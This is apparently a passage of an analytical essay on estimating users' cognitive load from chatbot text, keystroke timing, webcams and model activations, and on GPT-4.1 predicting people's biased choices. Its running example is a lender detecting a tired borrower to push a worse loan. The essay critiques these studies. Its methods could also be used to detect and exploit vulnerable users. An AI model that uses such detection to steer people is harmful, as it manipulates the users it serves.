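The load a reader feels depends on the reader's state as well as on how demanding the text is. A borrower may cope with a page of loan terms at noon but not at midnight, even though the page is the same.

The scores that Lepine and colleagues give to the model's replies measure demand. The researchers say this themselves about the intrinsic-load score, which is the same for everyone. In their results, the same level of demand apparently meant much more trouble for less experienced professionals than for more experienced ones. A one-standard-deviation rise in extraneous load went with a drop in quality of 0.61 points in the less experienced group and 0.22 points, which is within the range of chance, in the more experienced group.

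Their checks on the extraneous-load score also measure demand rather than felt load. They compared the score with standard readability formulas, which rate texts, and found that it correlated at 0.39 with the number of difficult words in a message and at 0.22 with a common estimate of the school grade needed to read it. These comparisons are sensible, and moderate correlations are what one would hope for if the score picks up something beyond vocabulary. Testing whether the score tracks felt load would require imposing load without changing the task and seeing whether the scores of people's messages rise.

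A lender can learn that its assistant's last reply was hard to follow without knowing what the borrower feels, and it could do some harm with that knowledge alone. But if two customers read the same reply and only one can't take it in, the lender can't tell which one from the difficulty of the reply. It has to use what the customers do next.

### When people ask again

Users who have difficulty understanding a chatbot sometimes ask again. In *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand*, Wang, Bilal and Zaman (2026) looked for such moments in about 43,100 conversations about finance and 41,500 about health, from people in the United States who had agreed to share their ChatGPT or Gemini histories for payment. They counted two behaviours as signs of difficulty: repeating or rewording an earlier request, and asking for clarification because the chatbot's answer made no sense to the user.

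To find repeated requests, they stripped each message down to its main words and compared it with every earlier message from the same user in that conversation. The similarity score is the largest of three numbers:

S = max(sequence match, shared words ÷ all distinct words, 0.85 × shared words ÷ words in the shorter message)

The sequence match compares the two messages character by character. A score of 0.72 or more counts as a repeat. The researchers chose this threshold after looking through examples in a pilot study.

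The rule catches some of the borrower's repeated questions and misses others. Suppose she asks "is there a fee for early repayment on loan B?" and later types "early repayment fee?" All three words of the later message appear in the earlier one, so it scores 0.85 and counts as a repeat. If she instead types "what if I pay it off sooner?", she is asking the same thing, but the messages share no main words, so the score is zero. "So which" is almost certainly too short for the rule to consider. The rule also counts a repeat if she asks what loan B would cost over three years and then over five, because the two questions match almost letter for letter, even though she is comparing loans properly.

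To classify requests for clarification, the researchers trained a small language model on messages they had labelled themselves. The model had to distinguish confusion about the subject ("what does this term mean") from confusion about the answer ("I don't get your answer"). In testing, it scored 0.971 out of 1 on a measure that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. However, GPT-5.5 generated some of the examples, and real users may express confusion less clearly.

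Reply length was a poor guide to difficulty. Longer replies were associated with fewer repeated requests in both finance and health, with the odds of a repeat roughly a quarter lower for each extra hundred words. In finance, length alone was not reliably associated with requests for clarification.

The link between reply length and confusion depended on other features of the reply. In finance conversations, longer replies went with less confusion if they were loosely packed, with plenty of small connecting words, and with more confusion if they were dense with nouns, verbs and adjectives. The extra words may help explain the content in a loosely packed reply but add more to remember in a dense one. A varied vocabulary went with fewer repeated requests when replies were short, but this association weakened as replies grew and disappeared at around 600 words. Wang and colleagues warn against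 treating that figure as a general threshold. Long replies made of short words and sentences still went with more confusion than short replies did. A readability formula counts syllables but doesn't measure the effort of comparing four options.

The user's goal mattered at least as much. In finance, conversations in which people were trying to learn about a topic had 2.57 times the odds of a clarification request compared with other conversations. Simple look-ups had lower odds than other conversations. This is roughly what we would expect from intrinsic load, but the models that Wang and colleagues report don't control for the number of messages in a conversation. People who are learning something probably talk for longer, and so have more chances to get confused.

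The users' messages offer little support for detecting difficulty from short, simple writing. Average message length had no reliable connection with whether users repeated themselves, and those who used simpler language repeated themselves slightly less. Both measures average everything a user wrote before the repeat, so they could miss a borrower who starts with full sentences and writes shorter, simpler messages in the last five minutes.

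Repeated requests also varied between products. Gemini conversations about finance had about four times the odds of a repeated request, a larger difference than that associated with any of the users' aims. The researchers caution that people chose their own chatbot, so this does not show that Gemini caused the repeats. But Gemini's users are surely not under four times the cognitive load, so something else about the products or the people who choose them produces many of the repeats. A detector tuned on one chatbot could therefore be badly wrong on another.

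Wang and colleagues found evidence of conversations going wrong badly enough for the user to do something about it, and they say plainly that they did not measure cognitive load. This evidence arrives late and leaves out everyone who was confused but said nothing.

### How a language model could form the estimate

The simplest way to estimate load with a language model is to ask it for a score. Lepine and colleagues did this to check their own method. They gave a model a definition of cognitive load, the message and some of the preceding conversation, and had it score the message. Its scores correlated with their measure of extraneous load at 0.30, so the two rankings shared about 9% of their variation. The correlation was higher, at 0.43, with the part of the measure that captures how muddled a single message is. The model rated messages, and nobody compared its ratings with the load the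 professionals felt. Since the researchers' own measure was also untested, even perfect agreement would not have shown that either method measures load accurately.

Direct prompting is so easy that companies may use it without knowing how accurate it is. A lender, for example, could add one sentence to its assistant's instructions asking it to judge how overwhelmed each customer seems.

A formula for estimating load needs the same check as a language model's opinion. *Pingquanqi (平权器)* (Wang, 2026) proposes a four-dimensional model that scores the user's state from conversation text alone. The model is part of a larger design meant to protect users from chatbots that waste their time, for example by ending sessions that have stopped being useful. The paper does not list a test of the score on people among its contributions, and "verified" in its claim of "verified research territory" refers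 to whether anyone had proposed the components before. Without evidence that the score rises when people are under load, it is best treated as a hypothesis about which signals matter.

#### Keeping track of a hidden state

A more systematic approach is to give the system an explicit user-state model, which is a running estimate of something about the user that the system cannot observe. The system updates the estimate after every message. For load, the rule would be:

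P(loaded | message) ∝ P(message | loaded) × P(loaded)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and the last term is the estimate before the message arrived. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of borrowers at this hour are under load, and that they are three times as likely as other borrowers to ask again about something they were already told. The estimate rises from 30% to 56% after one repeated question, and to 79% after a second. This assumes the two questions are independent evidence. If she is asking again because the app hides earlier messages, both questions have the same cause, which is unrelated to load, and the second should barely raise the estimate.

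Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Know You Before You Speak*, built a system of this general kind, called PUMA, for health counselling. The hidden states they have in mind include how uncertain a user is, how engaged, and how ready to act. PUMA keeps this changing state apart from its memory of lasting facts about the person, as a load detector would also have to. It also predicts how each possible reply would change the user's state, and picks the one with the lowest value of

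G = uncertainty about the user that would remain + expected distance from the preferred outcome

The model may ask a question only to learn more about the user, or say something because it expects this to move the user toward the preferred outcome. Luo and colleagues report better tracking of users' states and better long-run outcomes on counselling benchmarks. They chose counselling because its datasets include labels for the hidden states, but their description of the problem mentions no such labels for cognitive load. The method does not depend on which outcome is preferred. A health counsellor could choose "patient keeps taking her medicine", and a lender could choose "customer signs for loan B".

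An auditor could inspect an explicit estimate, but Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Mind2Dialogue*, trained models to respond to users' hidden states without producing one. They simulated users whose mood, concerns and trust changed during a conversation, and let a teacher model see those states while it wrote replies. They then trained other models on the conversations and the teacher's replies, with the states removed. The trained models improved at following users' preferences by 26.6 to 40.9 percentage points on one test. The gains in reasoning about what people believe were less consistent, and one of the three models got worse on two of the tests.

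If someone added cognitive load to the simulated states, the trained model might adjust to loaded users without anyone, including its operator, being able to tell when it decided that a user was loaded. But it would have learned from a simulator's idea of a loaded user. The researchers say that their states are control settings and do not measure anyone's mind, and the identical load ratings from Glinkowski's simulated young adults suggest that such an idea can be crude.

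#### Reading the model's activations

A model might also hold information about a user's load without stating it. As it processes a conversation, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, and a linear probe is a simple classifier that tries to read something off them. It calculates

p = softmax(Wh + b)

where h is the list of activations, W and b are the weights that the probe learns from labelled examples, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. Researchers have used probes to find traces of sentiment and political perspective, among other things.

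Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025), in *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, trained probes to detect whether persuasion in a conversation worked, the target's personality, and whether the persuader was appealing to logic, emotion or credibility. They did not train a probe for cognitive load. The probes read the activations of Llama-3.2-3b, a small openly available model, and needed only about 100 synthetic conversations for each label. In conversations between AI systems, the probe for success perfectly separated the persuaded from the unpersuaded by the second-last turn. In conversations where one person asked another to give to charity, it did best around the middle, where most of the persuading happened, and worse during the greetings and goodbyes.

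In one conversation the probe correctly detected when someone refused to donate, but then wrongly raised its estimate of success when the two speakers wished each other a nice day. In another, the estimate of a person's agreeableness fell sharply when they asked a clarifying question. Jaipersaud and colleagues suggest that the probe classified a request for information as resistance. Clarifying questions are also among the supposed signs of cognitive load, so a probe for load could easily misclassify curiosity as confusion.

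Training a probe for load would require conversations in which researchers knew which users were under cognitive load, ideally because they had imposed the load themselves. If the probe needs as few examples as the persuasion probes did, a small experiment would be enough to train it. It would then have to work on people and topics it had not seen, because it may have learned to recognise short messages or late-night small talk instead of load. Success would show that the model's activations contain information about load. To show that the model uses this information, researchers would have to alter the relevant activations and see whether its replies change.

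## Estimating load from timing, typing and other behaviour

The borrower's message "so which" looks the same in a transcript whether she typed it in two seconds or spent three minutes writing and deleting longer versions. The website could record this timing, which can add evidence about load that her words leave out. But whoever runs the website gets that evidence first, and the model may never receive it.

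### Who can observe what

A language model usually receives only the text of a conversation. *Aura* (Schuchert and Holz, 2026) describes models as "blind" to the user while generating a reply. Unless the application adds the time to each message, a model also can't distinguish a ten-second pause between messages from an overnight one.

The application can record much more. *Thinking Is Not Writing* (2026), a study of students writing essays with a chatbot, logged every message, button press and keystroke. This takes no special equipment. In *Does Peoples' Keyboard Typing Reflect Their Stress Level?*, Freihaut and Göritz (2021) used a script in an ordinary web page to record each key and the times it was pressed and released. Such a script could also capture text the user deletes before sending. If the borrower types "I can't afford" and then erases it, the lender could learn more from those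 three words than from the rhythm of her typing.

| Who | What they can usually observe |
|---|---|
| The model | The text, plus anything the application adds to it |
| The application | Also reply delays, time of day, session length, keystrokes, corrections and scrolling |
| The maker of a phone keyboard | Key timings and deletions across many apps, but not necessarily the assistant's replies |
| An application with microphone or camera access | Also pauses in speech, tone of voice and facial expression |

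In *Touchscreen typing pattern analysis for remote detection of the depressive tendency*, volunteers installed a keyboard that replaced the standard one in every app and recorded key timings, deletions and session length in the background.

These differences in access determine who could exploit load. A lender that runs its own application could estimate load with separate software and use the result to choose between two sets of instructions for the model. The model would then promote loan B more strongly to some customers without estimating load itself. A company that only provides the model to the lender would normally see the text and time of each request, but not keystrokes or scrolling.

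An application can also give the behavioural data to the model. *ExPerT* (2026) describes a system that gives a language model a typing summary for each word of a user's question, including speed and the number of backspaces. The system is meant to judge the user's expertise and tailor the answer to them, but a lender could give a model the same summary and ask it to judge cognitive load.

### What keystrokes contain

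Dwell time is how long a person holds a key down. Flight time is the gap between releasing one key and pressing the next. Together they give the interval between presses:

interval = dwell time + flight time

In an example from *ExPerT*, a user typing "molecules" held each key for 102 milliseconds on average and pressed the next key 10 milliseconds before letting go. This gives a flight time of −10 milliseconds and an interval of 92 milliseconds between presses. For "Explain", earlier in the same question, the average interval was over four seconds, with a standard deviation of more than 21 seconds, which suggests one very long gap among ordinary ones. A detector that used only the average would mistake a single long pause for very slow typing.

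Longer pauses and deletions reveal more about a writer's thinking than the millisecond timing of keystrokes within a word. *IRIS* (2026), which presents a tool for reviewing a document's history, classifies a long pause before a burst of text as planning, rapid typing as putting ideas into words, and a stretch with more than three deletions as reviewing. *Towards Cognitive Process-Aware Proactive Writing Support* (2026) uses similar traces to estimate what a writer is doing and choose what help to offer. However, these categories don't measure how much working memory the writer has to spare, since rested people also plan and revise.

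### Attempts to detect stress and demand

The best-known positive result is from Vizer, Zhou and Sears (2009), *Automated stress detection using keystroke and linguistic features*. They had 24 people write made-up emails under cognitive stress, under physical stress and in a neutral condition, then gave a classifier 42 features of the writing. It distinguished cognitive stress from the neutral condition with 75% accuracy, and physical stress with 62.5%. Guessing would be right half the time if the conditions were equally common. The features included properties of the text, such as the number of different words, as well as timing, so the 75% doesn't show how accurate timing alone would be.

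In 2015, David Brizan and colleagues reported a similar figure from a larger sample. About 350 people typed short answers to questions that ranged from recalling a fact to creating something new. A classifier using both typing rhythm and language distinguished high-demand from low-demand questions with up to about 72% accuracy, including for people whose typing it had not seen before. But the classifier detected how demanding the question was, which a lender already knows, rather than the load on the person answering it.

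Freihaut and Göritz tried to isolate the effect of stress on typing itself. In their laboratory experiment, 53 people typed six-digit strings after doing mental arithmetic, either with a ticking clock and the threat of further testing or in an easier, unmonitored version. In an online experiment, 924 people counted shapes under stressful or mild instructions and typed strings such as "Tz3j98". Participants reported more stress in the harder conditions, though the difference online was small. Of the eleven typing features in the laboratory data, only the average delay between keys differed reliably, at 589 milliseconds under high stress and 570 under low stress. Classifiers did not predict the condition better than chance in either experiment.

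This seriously challenges the idea that stress has one recognisable rhythm, but copying is a harsh test of whether typing reveals load in conversation. Someone copying "Tz3j98" has no sentence to plan, so they have little reason to make the long pauses that might reveal mental effort. Freihaut and Göritz also point out that Vizer and colleagues collected standardised typing but published results only for the free writing, which may mean that the standardised typing showed nothing.

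A third group got much better results by studying each person separately. Wetherell, Lau and Maxion (2023), in *The Effect of Socially Evaluated Multitasking Stress on Typing Rhythms*, had 116 people type a six-word phrase 80 times before and after fifteen minutes of multitasking while someone criticised their performance. Their algorithms accurately identified each individual's stressed typing, but the features that distinguished it varied from person to person, and none worked for everyone. Practice with the phrase may explain some of the change, since the stressed typing came second.

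Freihaut and Göritz had also tried to account for individual differences by subtracting each person's typing in one condition from their typing in another, but this did not help. Both results can be right. Subtracting a baseline works if everyone changes in the same direction under stress. If one person speeds up and another slows down, a detector has to learn each person's pattern from examples of that person under stress, which a lender doesn't have for a new customer.

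All of this work except Brizan's concerns stress, which only partly overlaps with load. ETH Zurich's *Detecting stress in the office from how people type and click* reports that typing and mouse movements predicted how stressed people felt better than their heart rate did. Stressed people made more typing mistakes and moved the pointer more often and less precisely. But heart rate is a weak baseline, and a borrower using her phone would produce no mouse data.

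### Thinking while typing

The clearest evidence that typing carries traces of thought comes from work on catching people who pass off copied text as their own. Condrey (2026), in *Detecting Cognitive Signatures in Typing Behavior for Non-Intrusive Authorship Verification*, starts from the idea that people composing a text pause before the difficult parts, whereas people copying one type at a steadier pace. He measures this with

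CLC = ρ(c, τ)

where c is a complexity score for each word, τ is the gap before the writer typed it, and ρ is a rank correlation, which is positive if the longer gaps tend to come before the more complex words. Condrey calls the result the Cognitive Load Correlation, and gives typical values of 0.35 to 0.55 for composing and below 0.15 for copying.

A classifier using seven timing features, including an approximation of this correlation, distinguished real composition from copying and several kinds of forgery with an AUC of 0.83 on essays by 4,971 writers. This means that, given a random real sample and a random fake one, it would rate the real one as more likely to be real 83% of the time. Condrey properly tested it on writers left out of its training. He works for a company, Writerslogic, so independent replication would be welcome.

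Despite its name, the correlation does not measure how loaded a writer is, since the rested borrower and the exhausted one are both composing. Load might raise the correlation by making difficult phrases take even longer, or lower it by adding pauses to easy phrases when the writer loses her place. Condrey's data don't show which happens, because nobody imposed load on the writers. The method is also better suited to long texts than to chat. Condrey calculates that it would be very reliable for documents of more than 1,500 words, or about 7,500 keystrokes, but ten thirty-word chat messages total only 300 words.

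Condrey rounds all timings to five milliseconds to make it harder to identify people by their typing. This changes a one-second pause by less than half a percent, so it would leave intact the pauses that a load detector would use.

### Typing after a bad night

Even if a lender can't detect load, it might hope to detect that the borrower, up at half past midnight, is tired, but one long-running study found little sign that typing speed reflects sleep. Smeaton, Krishnamurthy and Suryanarayana (2020), in *Keystroke Dynamics as Part of Lifelogging*, recorded the everyday typing of four people for more than six months, while a ring scored their sleep from 0 to 100 each night. They compared each day's typing speed for common pairs of letters with the previous night's score. For the person who typed most, with about 2.2 million keystrokes, the correlation was +0.21 for TH and −0.18 for CV, and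 the average across pairs was +0.014, which is practically zero. The other three showed no relationship either.

Four people are too few to establish a general rule, but the amount of data on each makes a large, consistent effect of sleep on their typing speed unlikely. The study is weaker evidence against an effect on pauses, because letter pairs mostly fall inside words and the published graphs omit gaps of more than a second. Condrey puts planning pauses at one to five seconds. Smeaton and colleagues also averaged over whole days, so they could not have detected someone slowing down between noon and midnight.

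Other researchers have found signs of sleepiness in typing. Giancardo, Sánchez-Ferro and colleagues (2015), in *Psychomotor Impairment Detection via Finger Interactions with a Computer Keyboard*, used only how long people held down the keys to detect sleep inertia, the grogginess that follows waking, in 14 healthy people, with an AUC above 0.9. In a two-month study of phone users, Visuri, Koskimäki and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Performance Measurements and the Impact of Sleep Quality*, found that people typed more slowly when they were also slower to tap the screen after a counter appeared in a reaction test. Both studies compared typing with something closer to the person's condition at that moment than a score for the whole night, but slow typing and slow reactions still don't show that someone has lost track of two loan totals.

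### What a pause can mean

Suppose the assistant sends the borrower a 400-word explanation and she answers four minutes later. That delay is the sum of several things:

reply delay = reading + thinking + typing + time away from the conversation

At 240 words a minute, reading alone takes her 100 seconds. She might have spent the rest of the time thinking hard or away from the screen. An application that logs scrolling and the first keystroke can separate some of these parts, but when nothing moves on the screen, it can't distinguish thinking about the loan from answering the door. In the 2026 study of biased choices in chatbot conversations, people under imposed load took longer to respond. Inferring load from a slow response is much harder, because load is only one cause of slowness.

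Researchers handle long gaps by picking a cut-off, and their choices vary widely. *Thinking Is Not Writing* discarded gaps of more than 30 minutes as breaks and counted any remaining gap as ten minutes at most, so 25 minutes spent putting a child to bed would count as ten minutes of activity. *An Investigation into Keystroke Dynamics and Heart Rate Variability* (Unni, Gowda and Smeaton, 2021) ignored any gap of more than one second between letters. Each rule may suit its own study, but a load detector would need the pauses between these two cut-offs and would have to work out what caused them.

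Slow typing can even be a sign of careful thought. *To What Extent Do Keystroke Dynamics Differentiate Correct from Incorrect Problem Solving* analysed students doing mathematics and found that the changes in typing that most often switched the prediction from a wrong answer to a right one were consistent with more deliberation. A borrower who pauses over the total cost of loan B and rewrites her question twice may be about to notice what is wrong with the offer.

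### Learning what is normal for one person

People differ so much in how they type that a single threshold for everyone would mostly sort them by skill and equipment. *Cognitive Writing Process Characteristics in Alzheimer's Disease* describes a copying task in which people aged 21 to 30 were fastest. Condrey notes that touchscreens produce quite different timings from keyboards, that people writing in a second language hesitate over words, and that people who dictate produce no keystrokes while composing. The obvious remedy is a personal baseline, a record of how each user normally types.

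A system needs time to learn a user's baseline, and chat provides little data. Unni and colleagues compared two people's typing with their heart rate variability, a common indicator of mental strain, and found little correlation. They relied on the ten most common letter pairs in English, and for one participant, only 44% of the five-minute windows contained any of them. Even heavy typing doesn't guarantee a stable pattern. Smeaton and colleagues ranked 200 letter pairs each day by how fast each person typed them. For a person who typed almost 10,000 keystrokes a day, the rankings correlated at 0.63 on average from one day to the next. For a person who typed about 6,000 a day, the correlation was only 0.21, lower than for someone who typed 1,000.

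A bank that has recorded a customer's typing for years could have a useful baseline. A lender dealing with her for the first time could use her first ten messages, but if she was already exhausted when she wrote them, the system would learn her exhausted typing as normal.

Accuracy in the laboratory may not carry over to customers either. Freihaut and Göritz excluded 15% of the people who finished their online study because of careless responses, technical problems or pauses, which is reasonable in an experiment but not an option for a product. A detector can also learn features of the laboratory task instead of cognitive load. *Continuous decoding of cognitive load from electroencephalography* describes this problem in brain recordings. Harder memory tasks slow people's responses, so a model may learn to recognise the timing of the response movement and then fail on a task that needs a different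 movement. A typing detector trained on people doing sums could fail in the same way when used on people comparing loans.

### Faces and voices

A camera avoids some of these problems because it works while the user reads. In Schuchert and Holz's system, Aura, a webcam program scores the user's expression for seven basic emotions and uses the scores to estimate whether the user is engaged, confused, frustrated or bored. The system combines each reading with its previous estimate and picks a response, such as an example, a summary or simpler wording. It can make this change in the middle of a reply, at the end of a sentence. To avoid reacting to momentary expressions, it changes its response only when the evidence persists and at least three seconds have passed since the last change.

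Twenty people used Aura to learn about easily confused concepts. They reported greater learning gains than with an ordinary Llama 3 model and spent 21% less time than with existing models. However, the comparison models did not adapt to the user. Giving everyone summaries and examples might have worked as well, so the study does not show how much the camera contributed. Schuchert and Holz treat facial expressions as noisy signals of a user's state, which seems right, since a borrower can understand an interest rate and still frown at it. Their system also does not estimate load directly, as none of its four states is load.

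A voice assistant could estimate load from pauses, speaking rate and tone, and it might also detect a crying child in the background. Silence is easier to interpret than in a text chat because the user has no page of text to read. But a caller may be silent because she is looking through her bank statements. Some people also always speak slowly, so a voice system would need a personal baseline too.

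### How many flagged users are loaded

Even a fairly accurate detector makes many mistakes when most users are not loaded. In an invented example, 300 of an assistant's 1,000 users are loaded. The assistant's detector has a sensitivity of 70% (it flags 70% of the loaded users) and a specificity of 80% (it leaves 80% of the others unflagged).

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loaded | 210 | 90 | 300 |
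| Not loaded | 140 | 560 | 700 |
| Total | 350 | 650 | 1,000 |

The share of flagged users who are loaded is

210 ÷ (210 + 140) = 60%

That is twice the 30% the lender would get by picking customers at random, but how much this helps a persuader depends on how differently loaded and unloaded people respond. The detector classifies 770 of the 1,000 users correctly, an accuracy of 77%, which is slightly better than Vizer and colleagues reported for cognitive stress. A detector that never flagged anyone would classify 700 correctly.

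The 60% also depends on how common load is. If only 100 of the 1,000 users were loaded, the same detector would flag 70 of them and 180 others, so only 28% of the people it flagged would be loaded. A detector's flags will therefore be correct more often in a laboratory study that puts half its participants under load than among ordinary customers at midday.

If the detector relies on slow typing and long pauses, the 140 people flagged by mistake will disproportionately be older people, people writing in a second language and people with hand problems that make typing difficult. Because they type slowly in every message, collecting more messages won't correct the error unless the system also learns what is normal for each of them.

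## Predicting biased choices from a chat transcript

A seller who can't tell whether a customer is under cognitive load might instead use a language model to predict from her conversation whether a certain wording would sway her. *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, by Stephen Pilli and Vivek Nallur of University College Dublin, comes closest to testing this. They had 1,648 people chat with a chatbot and then make a choice, and asked language models to predict each person's choice from the transcript. Load seems to have made some wordings more influential, though the evidence is weaker than the paper claims. The predictions hardly depended on what the person had written.

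### Two biases and six problems

The framing effect is a tendency to choose differently between the same options when they are worded differently. In one of the study's problems, which tests risky-choice framing, an accident has trapped 100 people in a tunnel. Plan A saves 25 of them for certain, while plan B has a one-in-four chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves no one. Half of the participants read this version, and the rest read that 75 people will die under plan A. The outcomes are identical, but in experiments like this people tend to prefer the certain option when they read about lives saved and the gamble when they read about deaths. A second problem, on attribute framing, gave the distance to two restaurants in either miles or minutes.

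The third problem, on goal framing, asked people to choose between a car and public transport for a ten-mile trip. Half of them also saw a note about how much carbon dioxide a commuter saves by giving up the car. The note adds information rather than just rewording the choice, but it is the closest thing in the study to a persuasive message. As printed in the paper, the note gives the saving as around 9 kg a day and more than 21,700 kg a year, although 9 kg a day is less than 3,300 kg a year.

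Status quo bias is a preference for an option because it is already in place. The three problems on this bias concerned a road-safety budget, an inherited investment and a choice between two college teaching jobs. Some participants saw the options side by side, and others read that one of them was the current arrangement. After a simple conversation, 51% of people chose to spend 60% of the budget on car safety and 40% on highways when that was the existing split, compared with 14% when the existing split was even.

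### The two conversations

In the simple conversation, the chatbot asked six yes-or-no questions, such as "Do you like listening to pop music?" The complex conversation began the same way and then added a puzzle. In the version about performing artists, the first artist plays three shows, earns 2,000 units per show and has a four-star rating. The second plays twice as many shows for the same pay and has the same rating. The third plays as many shows as the second, for half the first artist's pay, and has the first artist's rating. The fourth plays as many shows as the second, earns the same as the third and has two stars fewer than the first.

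Along the way, the chatbot asked participants which artist they preferred and why. It then told them to remember the fourth artist's details (six shows, 1,000 units and two stars) because it would ask for them later, and moved straight on to the choice. Participants had to decide about the tunnel or the teaching job while remembering these details. Other versions used houses, banks or apps instead of artists, and the subject was always different from that of the choice.

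Pilli and Nallur preregistered their hypotheses and methods. Each participant had one conversation and saw one version of one problem. The framing problems had 548 participants and the status quo problems 1,100. The chatbot used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, and followed a fixed script.

People reported more effort after the complex conversation and rated its mental demand 0.85 standard deviations higher in the framing experiments and 1.08 higher in the status quo experiments, both large differences. Their slower responses are weaker evidence of load, because the complex questions took longer to read and asked for reasons. The complex conversation was also longer, and Pilli and Nallur acknowledge that it may have caused boredom or fatigue as well as load.

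### What load did to people's choices

The study measures each bias with Cohen's h, which expresses the difference between two proportions:

h = 2 arcsin(√p₁) − 2 arcsin(√p₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of people choosing an option under the two wordings. The formula gives more weight to a gap near 0% or 100%, where the shares have less room to change. A rise from 50% to 60% gives an h of 0.2, which researchers conventionally call a small effect, and a rise from 50% to 74% gives 0.5, which they call medium.

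| Problem | h after simple conversation | h after complex conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Risky-choice framing | 0.205 | 0.730 |
| Attribute framing | 0.291 | 0.135 |
| Goal framing | 0.225 | 0.567 |
| Status quo: budget | 0.779 | 0.794 |
| Status quo: investment | 0.082 | 0.043 |
| Status quo: college jobs | 0.463 | 0.577 |

Load appears to have strengthened two of the three framing effects and changed status quo bias little. Pilli and Nallur cite earlier experiments that also found stronger framing effects under load, so the increases in framing are plausible. They call both increases statistically significant, but their calculation probably overstates the certainty.

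The confidence intervals, the ranges that plausibly contain each true effect, are too narrow, at about half the standard width. For attribute framing after the simple conversation, the interval runs from 0.093 to 0.489. That excludes zero, but the significance test beside it gives a p-value of 0.158, so chance could easily explain the effect. *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents*, a companion paper by the same two researchers, gives two intervals for the budget effect in the same people, 0.43 to 1.15 and 0.602 to 0.956. The wider one follows the usual formula.

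Neither increase is significant at the usual threshold. If load made no difference, a change as large as the one in risky-choice framing would occur by chance about 8% of the time, and a change as large as the one in goal framing about 26% of the time. Pilli and Nallur chose their sample size, about 44 people in each framing group, to detect a medium-sized difference between two groups, but showing that one effect is larger than another takes considerably more people.

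The goal-framing result also doesn't mean that loaded people were easier to persuade. The accuracy figures imply that 21 of the 44 people who saw the carbon dioxide note chose public transport after the simple conversation, and 17 of 44 after the complex one. Without the note, the number fell from 16 to 6. The effect grew because loaded people who saw no note mostly chose the car. A campaigner for public transport would have gained more by showing the note to loaded people, even though fewer of them would have chosen public transport.

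The investment problem showed no bias after either conversation, but two of its groups were poorly matched by sex. After the simple conversation, 45 of the 58 people who had inherited moderate-risk shares were women, compared with 10 of the 54 who had inherited high-risk shares. Random assignment would almost never produce such a gap, so something probably went wrong with recruitment or assignment. The companion paper still finds no bias after adjusting for sex and country, which is reassuring, but adjustment can't fully replace comparable groups.

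### How well GPT-4.1 predicted individual choices

Pilli and Nallur then asked language models to play each participant and make the same choice. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with three amounts of information: the choice problem alone, the problem plus the person's demographic details and an instruction to act as a study participant, or all of this plus the conversation. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 made the same choice as the participant.

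| Problem | Problem only | With personal details | With conversation too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky-choice framing | 52% | 62% | 60% |
| Attribute framing | 47% | 48% | 48% |
| Goal framing | 34% | 47% | 63% |
| Status quo: budget | 72% | 72% | 72% |
| Status quo: investment | 28% | 62% | 76% |
| Status quo: college jobs | 61% | 56% | 53% |

The conversation improved accuracy on goal framing and investment, but not on the other four problems. Pilli and Nallur take the two improvements as evidence that conversational context helps a model predict individual decisions.

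The obvious baseline is to predict the same answer for everyone. Always guessing "car" in the goal-framing problem would have been right about 66% of the time, slightly more often than GPT-4.1. About 76% of participants apparently chose the moderate-risk investment, so always guessing that would have matched GPT-4.1's best score. Always guessing an even budget split would have been right 73% of the time. This baseline requires knowing the most common answer in advance, so GPT-4.1's results still suggest some ability to identify it. But a prediction that is the same for everyone doesn't help a seller decide which customers to push.

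One group shows how the conversation raised the score. Of the 44 people who had the complex conversation and saw no carbon dioxide note, 38 chose the car. Given only the problem, GPT-4.1 predicted public transport for all 44 and was right 14% of the time. With personal details added, it predicted public transport for most of them. With the conversation added, it predicted the car for all 44 and was right 86% of the time. The conversation changed its prediction for the whole group but didn't help it identify the six people who chose public transport.

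Pilli and Nallur tested this even more directly by replacing the participants' replies with random text while keeping the chatbot's side of the conversation. Accuracy barely changed, so GPT-4.1 was mostly not using the words of the person whose choice it was predicting. The chatbot's questions sometimes affected the predictions, but a model can't use them to tell apart two people who were asked the same questions. In the companion paper, Pilli and Nallur conclude that the model captured "what humans tend to do" but not what a particular person was likely to do. They suggest that the replies were too short to reveal much, which seems likely, since many were just a yes or a no. The borrower's messages about fees and totals would contain more information, but nobody has shown that a model could use it to predict her choice.

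These results are hard to reconcile with Pilli and Nallur's warning, in the first paper's discussion, that models can infer a person's susceptibility to bias from dialogue patterns and demographic information alone. Removing the person's replies barely changed the accuracy of GPT-4.1's predictions. Removing the demographic details did not change how often it matched whether the group as a whole showed a bias, except when the instructions told it to act biased. The ethical concern is reasonable, but these experiments don't show that models can infer susceptibility this way.

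### Whether the models reproduced the effect of load

Pilli and Nallur write in their abstract that the models' predictions reproduced the "load-bias interactions observed in humans", meaning the way load changed the biases. To test this, they calculated how much each bias changed between the simple and complex conversations, for people and for each model. They then ranked the six changes and measured how well each model's ranking agreed with the human one. A correlation of 1 would mean the same order, and −1 the reverse.

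The highest correlation was 0.771 (p = 0.07), for GPT-4.1 with instructions to be "highly susceptible to cognitive biases" and to avoid overthinking. With two sets of more neutral instructions, the correlation was 0.600, which is weak evidence with only six problems to rank.

Pilli and Nallur tried seven models with three sets of instructions each, giving 21 correlations. With that many, we would expect one or two to be as strong as 0.771 in either direction by chance. Two were that strong, and the second was −0.771, for GPT-5 with the plainest instructions. All the correlations for GPT-5, its smaller version and Llama 4 were negative. None of the 21 was statistically significant at the usual threshold.

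Even the best correlation doesn't show how poor the match is, because it uses only the order of the changes. People's biggest increase was in risky-choice framing, from 0.205 to 0.730. GPT-4.1, when told to act biased, went only from 0.690 to 0.810 on that problem. Its biggest increase was on the college jobs, where load had no reliable effect on people. With the plainest instructions, its goal-framing effect got smaller after the complex conversation, while people's got larger.

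GPT-4.1 also exaggerated the biases. With the plainest instructions, its goal-framing effect after the simple conversation was an h of 2.216, about ten times the human figure, where the maximum possible is 3.14. When told to act biased, it showed a clear bias in 11 of the 12 combinations of problem and conversation, compared with six for people. A seller relying on it would greatly overestimate the effect of a change in wording.

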